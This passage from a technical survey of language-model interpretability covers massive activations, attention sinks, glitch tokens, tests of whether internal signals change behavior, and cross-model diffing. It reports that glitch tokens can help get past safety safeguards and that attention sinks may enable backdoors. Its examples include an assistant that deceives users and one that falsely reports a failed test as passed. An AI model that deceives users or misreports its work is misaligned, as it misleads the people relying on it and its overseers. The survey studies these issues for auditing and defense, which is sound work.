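where $s$ is a fixed direction and $\lambda_k$ is very large. A token twice as well aligned with $s$ gets four times the output, and a token that is not aligned gets almost none. All the affected dimensions have nearly the same $s$, which explains why they spike together and in fixed proportions.

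The first token aligns with $s$ because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. Each head can only return that token's own value vector, so the early attention layers apply the same linear transformation to it in every text, which turns it toward $s$. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) also concludes that this lack of mixing contributes to sinks and massive activations, whichever token comes first. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried every token in the vocabularies of seven models, more than 98% spiked when placed first. Periods and line breaks can spike later in a text because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

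A spike persists through the middle layers because each layer only adds to the residual stream, and these layers add values hundreds of times smaller than the spike. One or more late layers then cancel it by adding a value of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, this happens in layer 31 of 32.

Normalization is what connects the spike to the sink. Before each attention layer and each MLP, the model rescales the vector to a standard length:

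$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions. (This leaves out a learned scale factor for each dimension.) Take a token with 4,096 dimensions, all with magnitude 0.2. Its length is 12.8, and after normalization every magnitude is 1. Now raise two of the dimensions to 2,500 and 1,500. The length becomes about 2,915, so these two shrink to about 55 and 33, and the other 4,094 shrink to about 0.004. Almost nothing remains of the token's own content. All tokens that spike therefore look nearly the same to the attention layer and get nearly the same key. In heads whose queries point toward that key, the token becomes a sink.

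Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one design choice at a time, to find out which parts of this process are necessary. The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each attention layer and MLP | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
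| The same, but with the inputs to attention normalized only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each channel of the attention output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Training only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |

DynamicTanh squashes each number separately, so a large value in one dimension can't shrink the others. It removed the spikes, but sinks became more common. Training only on predictions late in a text produced few sinks, but the spikes were 11 times larger than in the standard model. Spikes and sinks can therefore exist without each other, though standard designs produce both. The largest activation ranged from 92 to 42,365 among models with almost the same perplexity, so its size is a poor guide to how well a model works.

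### Disagreements about function

Sun, Canziani and colleagues regard massive activations as implicit parameters because they give every later layer access to a constant vector, much as extra weights would. Attention sinks have a separate role. They let a head reduce its own output, and they mostly help heads that focus on nearby words. Either can be removed without hurting performance if the design provides a substitute.

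Qiu and colleagues argue that models use outliers to rescale the other dimensions. A large value in one dimension increases the length of the vector, so normalization shrinks all the others. In one of their models, the outlier was in dimension 304. The learned scale factor after normalization was close to 1 for most dimensions but as low as 0.004 for this one, so the model almost removed the outlier after using it to rescale the rest. Training failed when Qiu and colleagues capped activations at 100. When they instead added a small gate after each normalization, which let the model rescale directly, the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430 and prediction improved slightly.

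*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026) offers a third explanation, that attention sinks and massive activations both limit the mixing of tokens, since too much mixing would make the vectors at different positions hard to tell apart. In this account, sinks reduce mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations reduce mixing between those tokens and the sink. In models without massive activations, removing the sink token's value vector was enough to bring sinks back.

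These explanations overlap, since a head that attends to an almost empty token both shrinks its output and mixes less. The clearest conflict is over DynamicTanh, which did no harm in Sun, Canziani and colleagues' experiments but raised the final loss from 1.964 to 2.216 in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. Qiu and colleagues' DynamicTanh model could learn only at about a ninth of the learning rate (the size of each training step) that their standard model used. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used a low learning rate for their standard model too. Outliers may matter mainly for fast training, which would fit both results, but nobody has tested this directly.

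Researchers also disagree about whether sinks are passive. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contrasts two interpretations from earlier work, one in which the sink is an empty position for heads with nothing to attend to and another in which the model stores information there for later. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the sink's value vector points away from those of meaningful tokens and so cancels some of the noise from weak attention. The sink's role can also depend on the text, since *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) found heads that use a sink on some kinds of input and do useful computation on others.

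All of these explanations describe routine work the model does on every kind of text, and none involves harmful behavior. The dispute over them therefore gives no reason to doubt that massive activations and attention sinks are cosmetic anomalies, at least in the models researchers have examined.

Whether a model has massive activations and attention sinks depends heavily on its design. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss has a built-in sink for each attention head, and Qiu and colleagues found no massive activations in it and no sinks on real tokens, though some outlier dimensions remained. Qwen3-Next has gates in its attention layers, and its largest activation was only 38.5. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V4 also has a built-in sink, yet its first token can still attract a lot of attention. An auditor who compares two models with different designs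 may find a massive activation in only one of them, and the difference in design is the first explanation to check.

### Single weights and image models

A few weights are as important as massive activations. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single parameter out of billions, which they call a super weight, can raise a model's perplexity a thousandfold and reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. Super weights and massive activations are closely linked. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found unusually large weights in the MLPs that create spikes, consistent with Yu and colleagues' observations. Removing a super weight probably does much of its damage by removing the constant that later layers rely on.

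Large weights are not always super weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that super weights are critical in two sizes of OLMo, a fully open model, but found that zeroing the largest weights in some other models had no effect. It concludes that the extreme activations a weight produces are a better guide to whether it is a super weight than its size is.

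Vision transformers, which split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token, also have massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues found them in many of the vision models they examined, though less often than in language models. They occur in fixed dimensions but at different patches from image to image, since images have no equivalent of a period. Some vision models have registers, extra learned tokens that don't belong to any patch. "Vision Transformers Need Registers", the 2023 paper that introduced them, suggested that they collect information about the whole image. But Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the values of both registers and massive activations hardly depend on the image, and they interpret both as constants.

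### Glitch tokens

Most of the few tokens that did not spike in first position were rare characters from scripts with little training data. Their embeddings were still close to their random starting values. Similar gaps in training produce glitch tokens, vocabulary entries that make a model behave erratically.

Under-trained tokens exist because developers build the vocabulary separately from the model. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighboring tokens into a new one until the vocabulary is full. Developers typically run it on a smaller dataset than the one they use to train the model. If a username is common in the smaller dataset but missing from the training data, it gets a token that the model never learns to use. Merging also leaves behind fragments that seldom appear alone, such as "TheNitrome" in GPT-2's vocabulary,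 which was a step toward the username "TheNitromeFan".

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) showed how much it matters when a model and its vocabulary are trained on different data. GPT-J reuses GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on different data. Of the 999 most suspicious tokens in each model, they confirmed 200 as under-trained in GPT-J and 67 in the largest GPT-2. In GPT-NeoX, which was trained on the same dataset as its vocabulary, they confirmed only 10 of 993.

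They identified the suspicious tokens from the weights alone. A token's input embedding learns only when the token appears in the training text. In the meantime weight decay, a routine part of training that shrinks weights slightly at every step, may pull it toward zero. After $n$ steps without an appearance, its length is

$$\|e_n\| = (1-\eta\lambda)^n\,\|e_0\|,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. With $\eta = 0.0003$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, about 5% of the original length is left after 100,000 steps. A very short input embedding is therefore a warning sign.

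Models also have an output embedding for each token, which they use to calculate how likely that token is to come next. Training lowers the score of every token that was not the right answer. Tokens that are never the right answer receive almost the same updates, so their output embeddings point in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo averaged the output embeddings of tokens known to be unused and looked for other tokens whose embeddings pointed in a similar direction. They relied on this method when a model used one set of embeddings for both input and output.

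To confirm a candidate, they gave the model prompts that would make it repeat almost any normal token, and checked whether the candidate's probability stayed below 1%. In one version of OLMo, 191 of 49,575 tokens passed this test. Testing only the most suspicious 2% of tokens found 175 of the 191. In most of the models they studied, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary was under-trained by this measure.

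When a glitch token appears in a prompt, the model may produce garbled text, respond to something else or be unable to repeat the token. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "fortawesome", the name of an icon library. One model described it as a game about building forts, but answered correctly when a space split the name into "fort awesome". Mistakes like this can spread when an AI agent reads product names, database fields or code.

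Recent open models still have glitch tokens, though the number depends on the definition. Tang and colleagues asked ten models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, to repeat each token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. Between 11.9% and 19.5% of each vocabulary failed at least one task. Land and Bartolo used a much narrower test and confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B, or 0.4% of its vocabulary. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size, 11,733 tokens, or 9.1%, failed Tang and colleagues' repetition task alone. Most of these failures are probably ordinary mistakes and not signs that a token was missing from training.

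Evidence on closed models is much weaker. For Claude Opus 5, Tang and colleagues cite a forum post, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, about strange responses to the words "see the below". The post suggests that the model was continuing what looked like an unfinished prompt, and the words are common. For GPT-5, they cite *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a 2025 post that used the weights of gpt-oss to argue that OpenAI's training data included phrases from adult websites. A commenter objected that many factors affect the length of an embedding and that only ablations could settle the question. Too much training data can also produce an unusual embedding, as *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) suggests for groups of ethically concerning words in a small Qwen model.

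There is still reason to expect some under-trained tokens in closed models, because developers reuse vocabularies. The vocabulary of OpenAI's *gpt-oss* has 201,088 tokens and extends the one used for GPT-4o, according to the model card. A token that was rare in later training data would remain in a reused vocabulary.

Tang and colleagues repaired most glitch tokens without changing the model. They replaced each one in the input with other tokens that spell the same characters. On average, 85% of the glitch tokens then passed all three tasks. In these cases the problem was the token, since the model could handle the same characters when they were tokenized differently.

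### Compression and misuse

The size of an anomaly is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The largest activations in a language model are harmless constants, while a glitch token can disrupt a whole response even if its input embedding is close to zero. Harmless anomalies can still matter to engineers and attackers.

Outliers make it harder to compress a model by quantization, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 values. If these are spread evenly between −2,600 and 2,600, they are almost 350 apart, so the many activations near 0.2 become indistinguishable. Practical methods reduce this problem by using separate scales for different parts of the model, but outliers still lower performance. Qiu and colleagues compressed the weights and activations of two models with about 25 billion parameters to four bits. On math problems in several languages, scores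 fell from 59.3% to 51.9% for a model with large outlier dimensions, and from 59.7% to 56.8% for a version with extra gates that kept outliers small. Methods that clip or delete outliers without a substitute such as these gates risk removing a constant that the model needs, so a compressed model needs its own tests.

Some evidence suggests that under-trained tokens and attention sinks could be misused. Land and Bartolo warn that under-trained tokens could help people get around a model's safeguards. When Tang and colleagues put glitch tokens into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe responses nearly four times as often as when ordinary tokens replaced them. A token with this effect isn't cosmetic, even if it got into the vocabulary by accident. Sun, Canziani and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shang and colleagues that describes attention sinks as a gateway for planting backdoors in unlearning,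 which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. The sink itself would still be a normal part of the model, so an auditor would have to look for the backdoor attached to it.

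## Testing whether an anomaly changes behavior

A real anomaly may still do nothing, even if a probe can read it perfectly.

### Why a readable signal may have no influence

A component affects the output only through the weights applied to it. In GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, each MLP computes 3,072 neuron activations, and its output weights reduce them to 768 numbers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) points out that at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on the layer's output. A probe on the neurons could find a perfect signal in those dimensions, even though deleting it would not change the model's output.

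A model can also compute a signal for one purpose without using it for another. For example, it might represent how urgent a patient's message is because urgency helps predict the patient's next words, even though this representation has no effect on the advice it gives.

### Ablation, steering, patching and attribution

Let $x$ be an activation vector and $d$ a direction of length 1. The dot product $x \cdot d$ measures how far $x$ extends along $d$. Ablation removes that part, and steering adds a chosen amount $a$ of the direction:

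$$x' = x - (x \cdot d)\,d \qquad\qquad x' = x + a\,d$$

This ablation sets the value along $d$ to zero. Researchers often use the average value instead, because zero may itself be abnormal, as it was for massive activations.

Activation patching uses a value from another input. For example, researchers run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations of one component. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in" and insert the saved values. If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably carries information about the landmark or its location. To patch only along $d$, from input $A$ into input $B$, they compute

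$$x_B' = x_B + (x_A \cdot d - x_B \cdot d)\,d.$$

Attribution estimates such effects without intervening. If $g$ is the gradient of an output score with respect to the activations $x$, a small change $\Delta$ in $x$ changes the score by about $g \cdot \Delta$. One gradient calculation estimates the effect of every component, whereas patching needs a new run for each. The estimate is a linear approximation, so it can be wrong for large changes.

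Ablation tests necessity, meaning whether the behavior weakens without the component. Steering tests a limited kind of sufficiency, meaning whether activating the component produces the behavior while the rest of the model works normally. In a stricter test of sufficiency, researchers replace everything outside the component with reference values and measure how much of the behavior remains. Patching can test sufficiency by copying activations from an input that produces the behavior into one that doesn't, or necessity by copying in the other direction. Attribution establishes neither, but it helps researchers choose which components to test.

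Suppose a coding assistant has to report on a software test that failed, and will write either "passed" or "failed". A simplified model has two activations, $x = (1, 3)$, and the log odds of the false answer "passed" are $z = w \cdot x$, where $w = (1, 0.5)$. So $z = 2.5$, and the probability of "passed" is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, or 92%. Researchers suspect the direction $d = (0.6, 0.8)$. Since $x \cdot d = 3$, ablating $d$ changes the activations to $(1, 3) - 3 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (-0.8, 0.6)$.

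| Intervention | Activations | Log odds | Probability of "passed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 3) | 2.5 | 92% |
| Ablate $d$ | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.5 | 38% |
| Steer along $d$ with $a = 2$ | (2.2, 4.6) | 4.5 | 99% |
| Patch along $d$ from an honest answer with $x \cdot d = 1$ | (−0.2, 1.4) | 0.5 | 62% |
| Ablate $u = (1, -2)/\sqrt{5}$ | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 92% |

In the last row, a probe could easily detect the value of −2.24 along $u$, but removing it changes nothing because $w \cdot u = 0$.

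Attribution predicts the effect of ablating $d$ on the log odds exactly, because $z$ is linear in $x$. For the probability, it predicts a drop of 21 percentage points, but the true drop is 55. The prediction is too small because it uses only the gradient at the starting point, near 92%, where the probability changes more slowly than it does further down.

### Encoded knowledge and action in clinical triage

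In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether researchers can use information encoded in a model to correct its behavior. They gave 400 patient cases to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. According to physicians, 144 of the cases contained a hazard. The model's written answers identified 65 of those 144, or 45%. A linear probe on its activations scored a random hazardous case higher than a random harmless one 98.2% of the time (its AUROC).

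The gap is smaller than it appears from these numbers. Basu and colleagues searched the answers for a list of phrases that included "call your doctor" but not wordings such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better list, the model's detection rate rose to 73%. The probe's score may also be inflated. Of the 200 cases that a physician wrote for the experiment, 132 were hazardous, compared with 12 of the 200 real patient messages. A probe that only distinguished the physician's cases from the real messages would have had an AUROC of about 83%. Even with the better list, though, the model missed 39 hazards.

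Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards and scored the results with the original phrase list. One of their methods required a different model, Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 labeled concepts.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress hazard concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Suppress random concepts (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
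| Fix 20 hazard latents of an SAE at high values | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Steer at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Steer at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steer at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Random direction at layer 23, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Steer at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The steering direction was the difference between the average activations for detected and missed hazards. Basu and colleagues call the layer 22 version activation patching, but it adds a direction, as steering does. At strength 1, it did no better than a random direction. At strength 10, it corrected 15 more cases than it spoiled, but the model still missed 60 of the 79 hazards it had missed before. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time to test a random direction at that strength. At strength 5, a random direction corrected 3 cases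 and spoiled 9, so the chosen direction probably has some specific influence.

The SAE result is the most striking because 3,695 latents were associated with hazards, yet fixing the top 20 changed no answers. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated, but they did not test this. About 1,455 latents were active per token, so 20 may have been too small a part of the signal. Replacing activations with an SAE's imperfect reconstruction also usually changes a few answers, so the lack of any change may mean the intervention did not work as intended.

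The probe can still be useful despite these results. Basu and colleagues suggest using one as a separate monitor that refers doubtful cases to a person. An anomaly that reliably signals harm can be safety-critical even if steering it has no effect.

### Steering beyond the normal range

Stronger steering is more likely to have an effect, but also more likely to break the model. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) steered several models toward and away from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Mistral 7B worked normally at strengths from −2.5 to 2.5 but produced no usable text at −6, while Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3.5 Mini stayed stable at every strength tested. If an unwanted behavior disappears in Mistral at −6, it may be only because the model can no longer produce usable text.

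Standard tests may not reveal the damage caused by steering. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that declines in knowledge or fluency did not predict the incoherence that strong persona steering caused in text. *Why Steering Works* (2026) explains the damage by assuming that normal activations lie near a low-dimensional surface and later layers become less reliable as steering moves activations away from it.

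A model can also give a coherent, expected answer for an abnormal reason. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) built a small network with three hidden units that sorts inputs into class A and class B. On natural inputs, only the first two units become active, and they signal class A. Grant and colleagues then added the average difference between the classes to a class B input. The network switched to class A, as expected, but only because the third unit became active. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the intervention had reproduced the normal mechanism. Grant and colleagues also showed that several common interventions push the activations of real models outside their natural distribution, though this alone doesn't make conclusions drawn from those interventions wrong.

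Successful steering doesn't show that a user could cause the same behavior with a prompt. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under realistic assumptions, steered activations almost never exactly match those from any prompt. But even a tiny, harmless change to the activations would usually prevent an exact match. The paper's experiments, which searched for prompts whose activations came close to the steered ones, are more informative. The prompts they found did not reproduce the steered responses, though a prompt could still cause similar behavior through different activations.

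### Random directions also change outputs

Any large enough change to the activations can alter a model's output, so a steering result needs a comparison with random directions of the same length. In the triage experiment, suppressing random concepts corrected more missed hazards than suppressing the relevant ones.

*CounterSteer* (2026) used steering to protect AI agents from malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. Attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time with the chosen steering direction, compared with 19.1% for a matched random control. However, two of the random directions harmed the agents' ordinary work more than the chosen one did, so much of that harm came from the size of the change rather than its meaning. The comparison used only six random directions, and the chosen direction's advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.125). A direction that outperforms every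 control can reach the usual 5% threshold only if there are at least 19 controls.

The effect of random directions also depends on the model, so a control run on one model can't replace a control run on another. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane, found that random planes had little or no effect in five of six models but caused erratic changes in Qwen2.5-3B.

### Other components can compensate

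Ablation can make an important component look unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that disabling one attention layer caused another to compensate by increasing its own effect, a phenomenon called self-repair.

The best-studied example is GPT-2 small's completion of sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help write the correct name, "Mary", which the model normally favors over "John" by 2.57 in log odds. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all three changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

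Gong and colleagues prove that when a backup is completely dormant, tests of single components in the intact model can't distinguish it from an irrelevant one. Their method measures how much the effect of removing a component grows once the main components are gone:

$$\text{score}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ after the main set} - \text{effect of removing } u \text{ alone}.$$

Removing three heads identified the eight backups among the other 141 heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. Removing other groups of three heads did similar damage but did not reveal the backups.

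*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a different explanation, in which the compensating components were already active before the ablation. Suppose that one component adds 5 to the log odds of an answer, and a later component responds by subtracting 2. Ablating the first component also ends the subtraction, so the log odds fall by 3 rather than 5. The later component no longer has a signal to oppose, and this makes it look as if it is compensating for the loss.

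To test this, Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in the main component gradually while four models judged statements true or false. They called its strength $\lambda$, with 1 for the normal value, 0 for a neutral midpoint and −1 for the value from the opposite statement. If a component switched on only after the signal was lost, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Instead, the contributions of most later components followed a straight line,

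$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where "own" is the contribution at the midpoint and $\gamma$ is the response to the signal. Of 81 components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the signal. On GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, and all seven opposed it. The line holds only for $\lambda$ between −1 and 1.

The disagreement matters in practice because researchers can look in an intact model for a component that always counteracts another, but they can't see a backup there if it is inactive until the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues also show that setting a component to zero, to its average or to a value from another input corresponds to different values of $\lambda$, which vary with the prompt, so results from different kinds of ablation are not directly comparable. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing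 and Nanda, 2024) found that self-repair was usually incomplete, varied greatly between prompts and sometimes overshot the original effect.

### Patches that work through a dormant path

Patching along a single direction can produce an effect that the component doesn't normally have. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that has three hidden units, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and an output of $2h_2 + h_3$. The network returns its input $x$, which reaches the output only through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while $h_2$ is always zero but would affect the output if it changed.

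Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for an input of 5, even though $h_3$ hasn't changed. This happens because the variation in the unread unit, $h_1$, activates the dormant unit, $h_2$.

The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 small on the name task. Patching one MLP direction, which was trained to have the largest possible effect, reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Patching the whole MLP increased the preference by 8%. Removing the part of the direction that the output weights ignore cut the effect to 13.5%. If the MLP carried the information, removing an unread part should have made little difference.

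This interpretation is disputed. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, Wu and colleagues rejected it in 2024. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that in the toy network, a change of coordinates would make the illusory direction the faithful one. Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a more general explanation, that the training objective produces the excess. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two runs' activations and $g$ is the gradient, the effect of patching along $d$ is approximately

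$$(g \cdot d)(\Delta \cdot d).$$

Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to the effect of patching the whole state. For example, if $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $g = (0, 1)$, the input changes only the first number and the output depends only on the second, so patching the whole state has no effect. But patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $g$ has an effect of 0.5, and patching along the direction perpendicular to that has an effect of −0.5. Training that rewards a larger effect will select the first direction and not the second.

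On a benchmark called CausalGym, directions trained in this way typically score two to three times as high as patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of this excess by changing only the objective, so that it targeted the effect the network itself produces. Patching the whole state at the same location is therefore a useful check. If a direction has a much larger effect than the whole state that contains it, the size of that effect is not evidence that the model normally uses that direction.

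### Testing the claim "this latent causes deception"

Barez and colleagues propose evaluating claims about a model's internals on five dimensions. The last column below applies them to a latent that auditors believe causes an assistant to deceive its users.

| Dimension | Question | Check for the deception latent |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do estimated effects match measured ones? | Compare gradient estimates with ablations in the same conversations |
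| Completeness | How much of the behavior does the component explain? | Count the deceptive answers that change when the latent is ablated |
| Stability | Does the result survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Retrain the dictionary with another seed, and paraphrase the prompts |
| Causal validity | Is the component necessary, sufficient and specific? | Ablate the latent, test it alone, and measure effects on other behaviors |
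| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | See whether people who know the label predict deception better |

The claim is about causes, so causal validity matters most. Barez and colleagues define scores for its three parts. If $M$ is the rate of deceptive answers,

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{latent ablated}}}{M_{\text{normal}}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_{\text{all else replaced}}}{M_{\text{normal}}}.$$

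Specificity is the effect on deception divided by the total effect on all the behaviors tested, including deception.

Suppose the assistant deceives users in 40% of test conversations, and in 10% after the auditors ablate the latent. Necessity is 1 − 10/40, or 0.75. When the auditors instead keep the latent and replace everything else with reference values, the rate is 2%, so sufficiency is 2/40, or 0.05. Ablation lowers the deception rate by 30 percentage points, but it also changes the rate of false statements in fiction by 20 points and refusals by 10, so specificity is 30/(30 + 20 + 10), or 0.5. These results would support a narrower claim, that the assistant usually needs this latent to deceive users in these tests but also uses it for other things. The low sufficiency is unsurprising because one latent can't produce an answer by itself. Barez and colleagues note that even whole circuits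 are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. The auditors should repeat the ablation with random latents of similar activity before accepting any of these scores.

Steering would add little to this case. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found deception among the behaviors easiest to induce by steering. If steering easily makes a model lie, success with one latent is weak evidence that the latent causes the model's lies in normal use. Ablating the latent in conversations where the assistant deceives without being steered would give better evidence.

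The framework doesn't settle how high a score must be, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that any threshold may be arbitrary.

### What a null result shows

Suppose instead that the auditors ablate the latent in 1,000 conversations and the answers don't change. They should first check whether the latent was active. If $x \cdot d = 0$, the ablation formula returns $x$ unchanged, so the test could not have found an effect. They should also run the same procedure on a latent with a known effect, to check that it can detect one. This control would have made the zero from the SAE in the triage experiment much easier to interpret. Finally, they should look for backups, which take over when the latent is ablated, and ablate them together with it.

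A null result also has a margin of error. Basu and colleagues corrected none of 79 missed hazards with the SAE, but the 95% confidence interval for the correction rate extends to 4.6%. The interval applies only to cases like those 79. If a latent affects one conversation in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 will contain no such conversation about 90% of the time.

If an effect depends on context, more trials in the same context may not reveal it. Grant and colleagues added a third class and a context signal to their small network. When the signal was 0.5, their intervention made the network choose class A, as intended. At 0.9, the same intervention made it choose the third class, which it would not have chosen in that context without the intervention.

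The auditors can conclude that the assistant did not need the latent in those conversations if the latent was active, the procedure could detect known effects, and removing likely backups made no difference. This supports a verdict of "cosmetic", but the anomaly remains unresolved until they know what other situations activate the latent.

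## Narrowing thousands of model differences to a few

An ablation test like the one on the deception latent can take hundreds of conversations. Auditors can do that for a few latents, but a comparison of two models may produce thousands. Model diffing therefore uses quick filters to discard most candidates and runs the slower causal tests only on the rest. The filters need as much scrutiny as the tests, because a dangerous latent that a filter discards is never tested.

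### A crosscoder with reserved places

Most model diffing compares a model with its own fine-tuned version. But a newly released model often has a different architecture from the ones auditors know, with a different vocabulary and activation vectors of a different length. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared two such pairs of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. When the two models split the same text into different tokens, such as "1989" in one and "198" and "9" in the other, Jiralerspong and Bricken matched the stretches of text and kept the activations at the last token of each.

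A BatchTopK crosscoder avoids the false "exclusive" latents that an L1 penalty creates, but it tends to miss real ones. Training favors shared latents because they help reconstruct both models' activations, while an exclusive latent helps with only one model's. In preliminary work with toy models, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues concluded that exclusive features compete for the remaining latents. The latents that represent these features activate often and respond to several subjects, which makes them hard to interpret.

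Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) reserves places for exclusive features. It divides a dictionary of 131,072 latents into three partitions: 5% for model A ($I_A$), 5% for model B ($I_B$) and 90% for both ($I_S$). Each model's activations are rebuilt from its own partition and the shared one:

$$\hat{x}^A = \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^B.$$

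Training minimizes the sum, over all pairs of activations, of

$$\|x^A-\hat{x}^A\|_2^2 + \|x^B-\hat{x}^B\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third, with $\alpha = 0.03$, trains dead latents to predict what the active ones missed, which can bring them back into use. A latent in $I_A$ has no direction in model B, so model B's error can't pull it toward a shared feature.

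To test the design against a known answer, Jiralerspong and Bricken created 2,048 artificial concepts, of which 102 existed in only one of two simulated models. The DFC recovered more of those 102 than a standard crosscoder did. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than concepts, which is probably normal for real models. It also usually produced more false positives, meaning "exclusive" latents that matched a shared concept or no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because later tests can remove false positives but can't recover missed features.

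The reserved partitions probably encourage these errors. Training favors using all 6,554 places in each partition, whether or not the model has that many exclusive features, and features that both models share can easily fill them.

### From 26,000 latents to eight

For real models there is no answer key, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score. They trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations, without using the crosscoder, and translated a latent's direction from one model to the other. They then steered each model with its own version of the direction. A language model, Claude Opus 4.1, rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the score is

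$$\text{exclusivity} = 6 - \text{similarity}.$$

A score of 5 means that the effect did not carry over. One latent with that score made Llama write about floating islands, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat "the user is the user". Qwen can surely write about floating islands too, so the score may reflect a failed translation. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore claim only that one model represents the concept with a direction that has no linear counterpart in the other, though both models may be able to write about it.

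Even a truly exclusive latent is usually unimportant. A random sample of latents with the top score included ones for hiking trails, leap years, dowries and the web framework Django. Three filters narrow the list. The first removes dead latents, those inactive for 10 million tokens in a row. The second removes uninterpretable latents. Claude receives a latent's label and 20 texts, 10 that strongly activate the latent and 10 random ones, and the latent passes if Claude sorts at least 80% of them correctly. The third removes inert latents, those that have no recognizable effect on what the model writes when steered.

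Thousands of latents passed the first two filters, too many to study by hand, so Jiralerspong and Bricken had Claude flag labels that suggested harmful content or worrying behavior. They then used steering to test the flagged latents for effects.

| Latents in the exclusive partition | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek model | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not dead | 5,929 | 5,178 | 6,505 | 6,532 |
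| Also interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 | 5,376 | 5,455 |
| Flagged by label | 251 | 351 | 185 | 276 |
| Presented as having a clear steering effect | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

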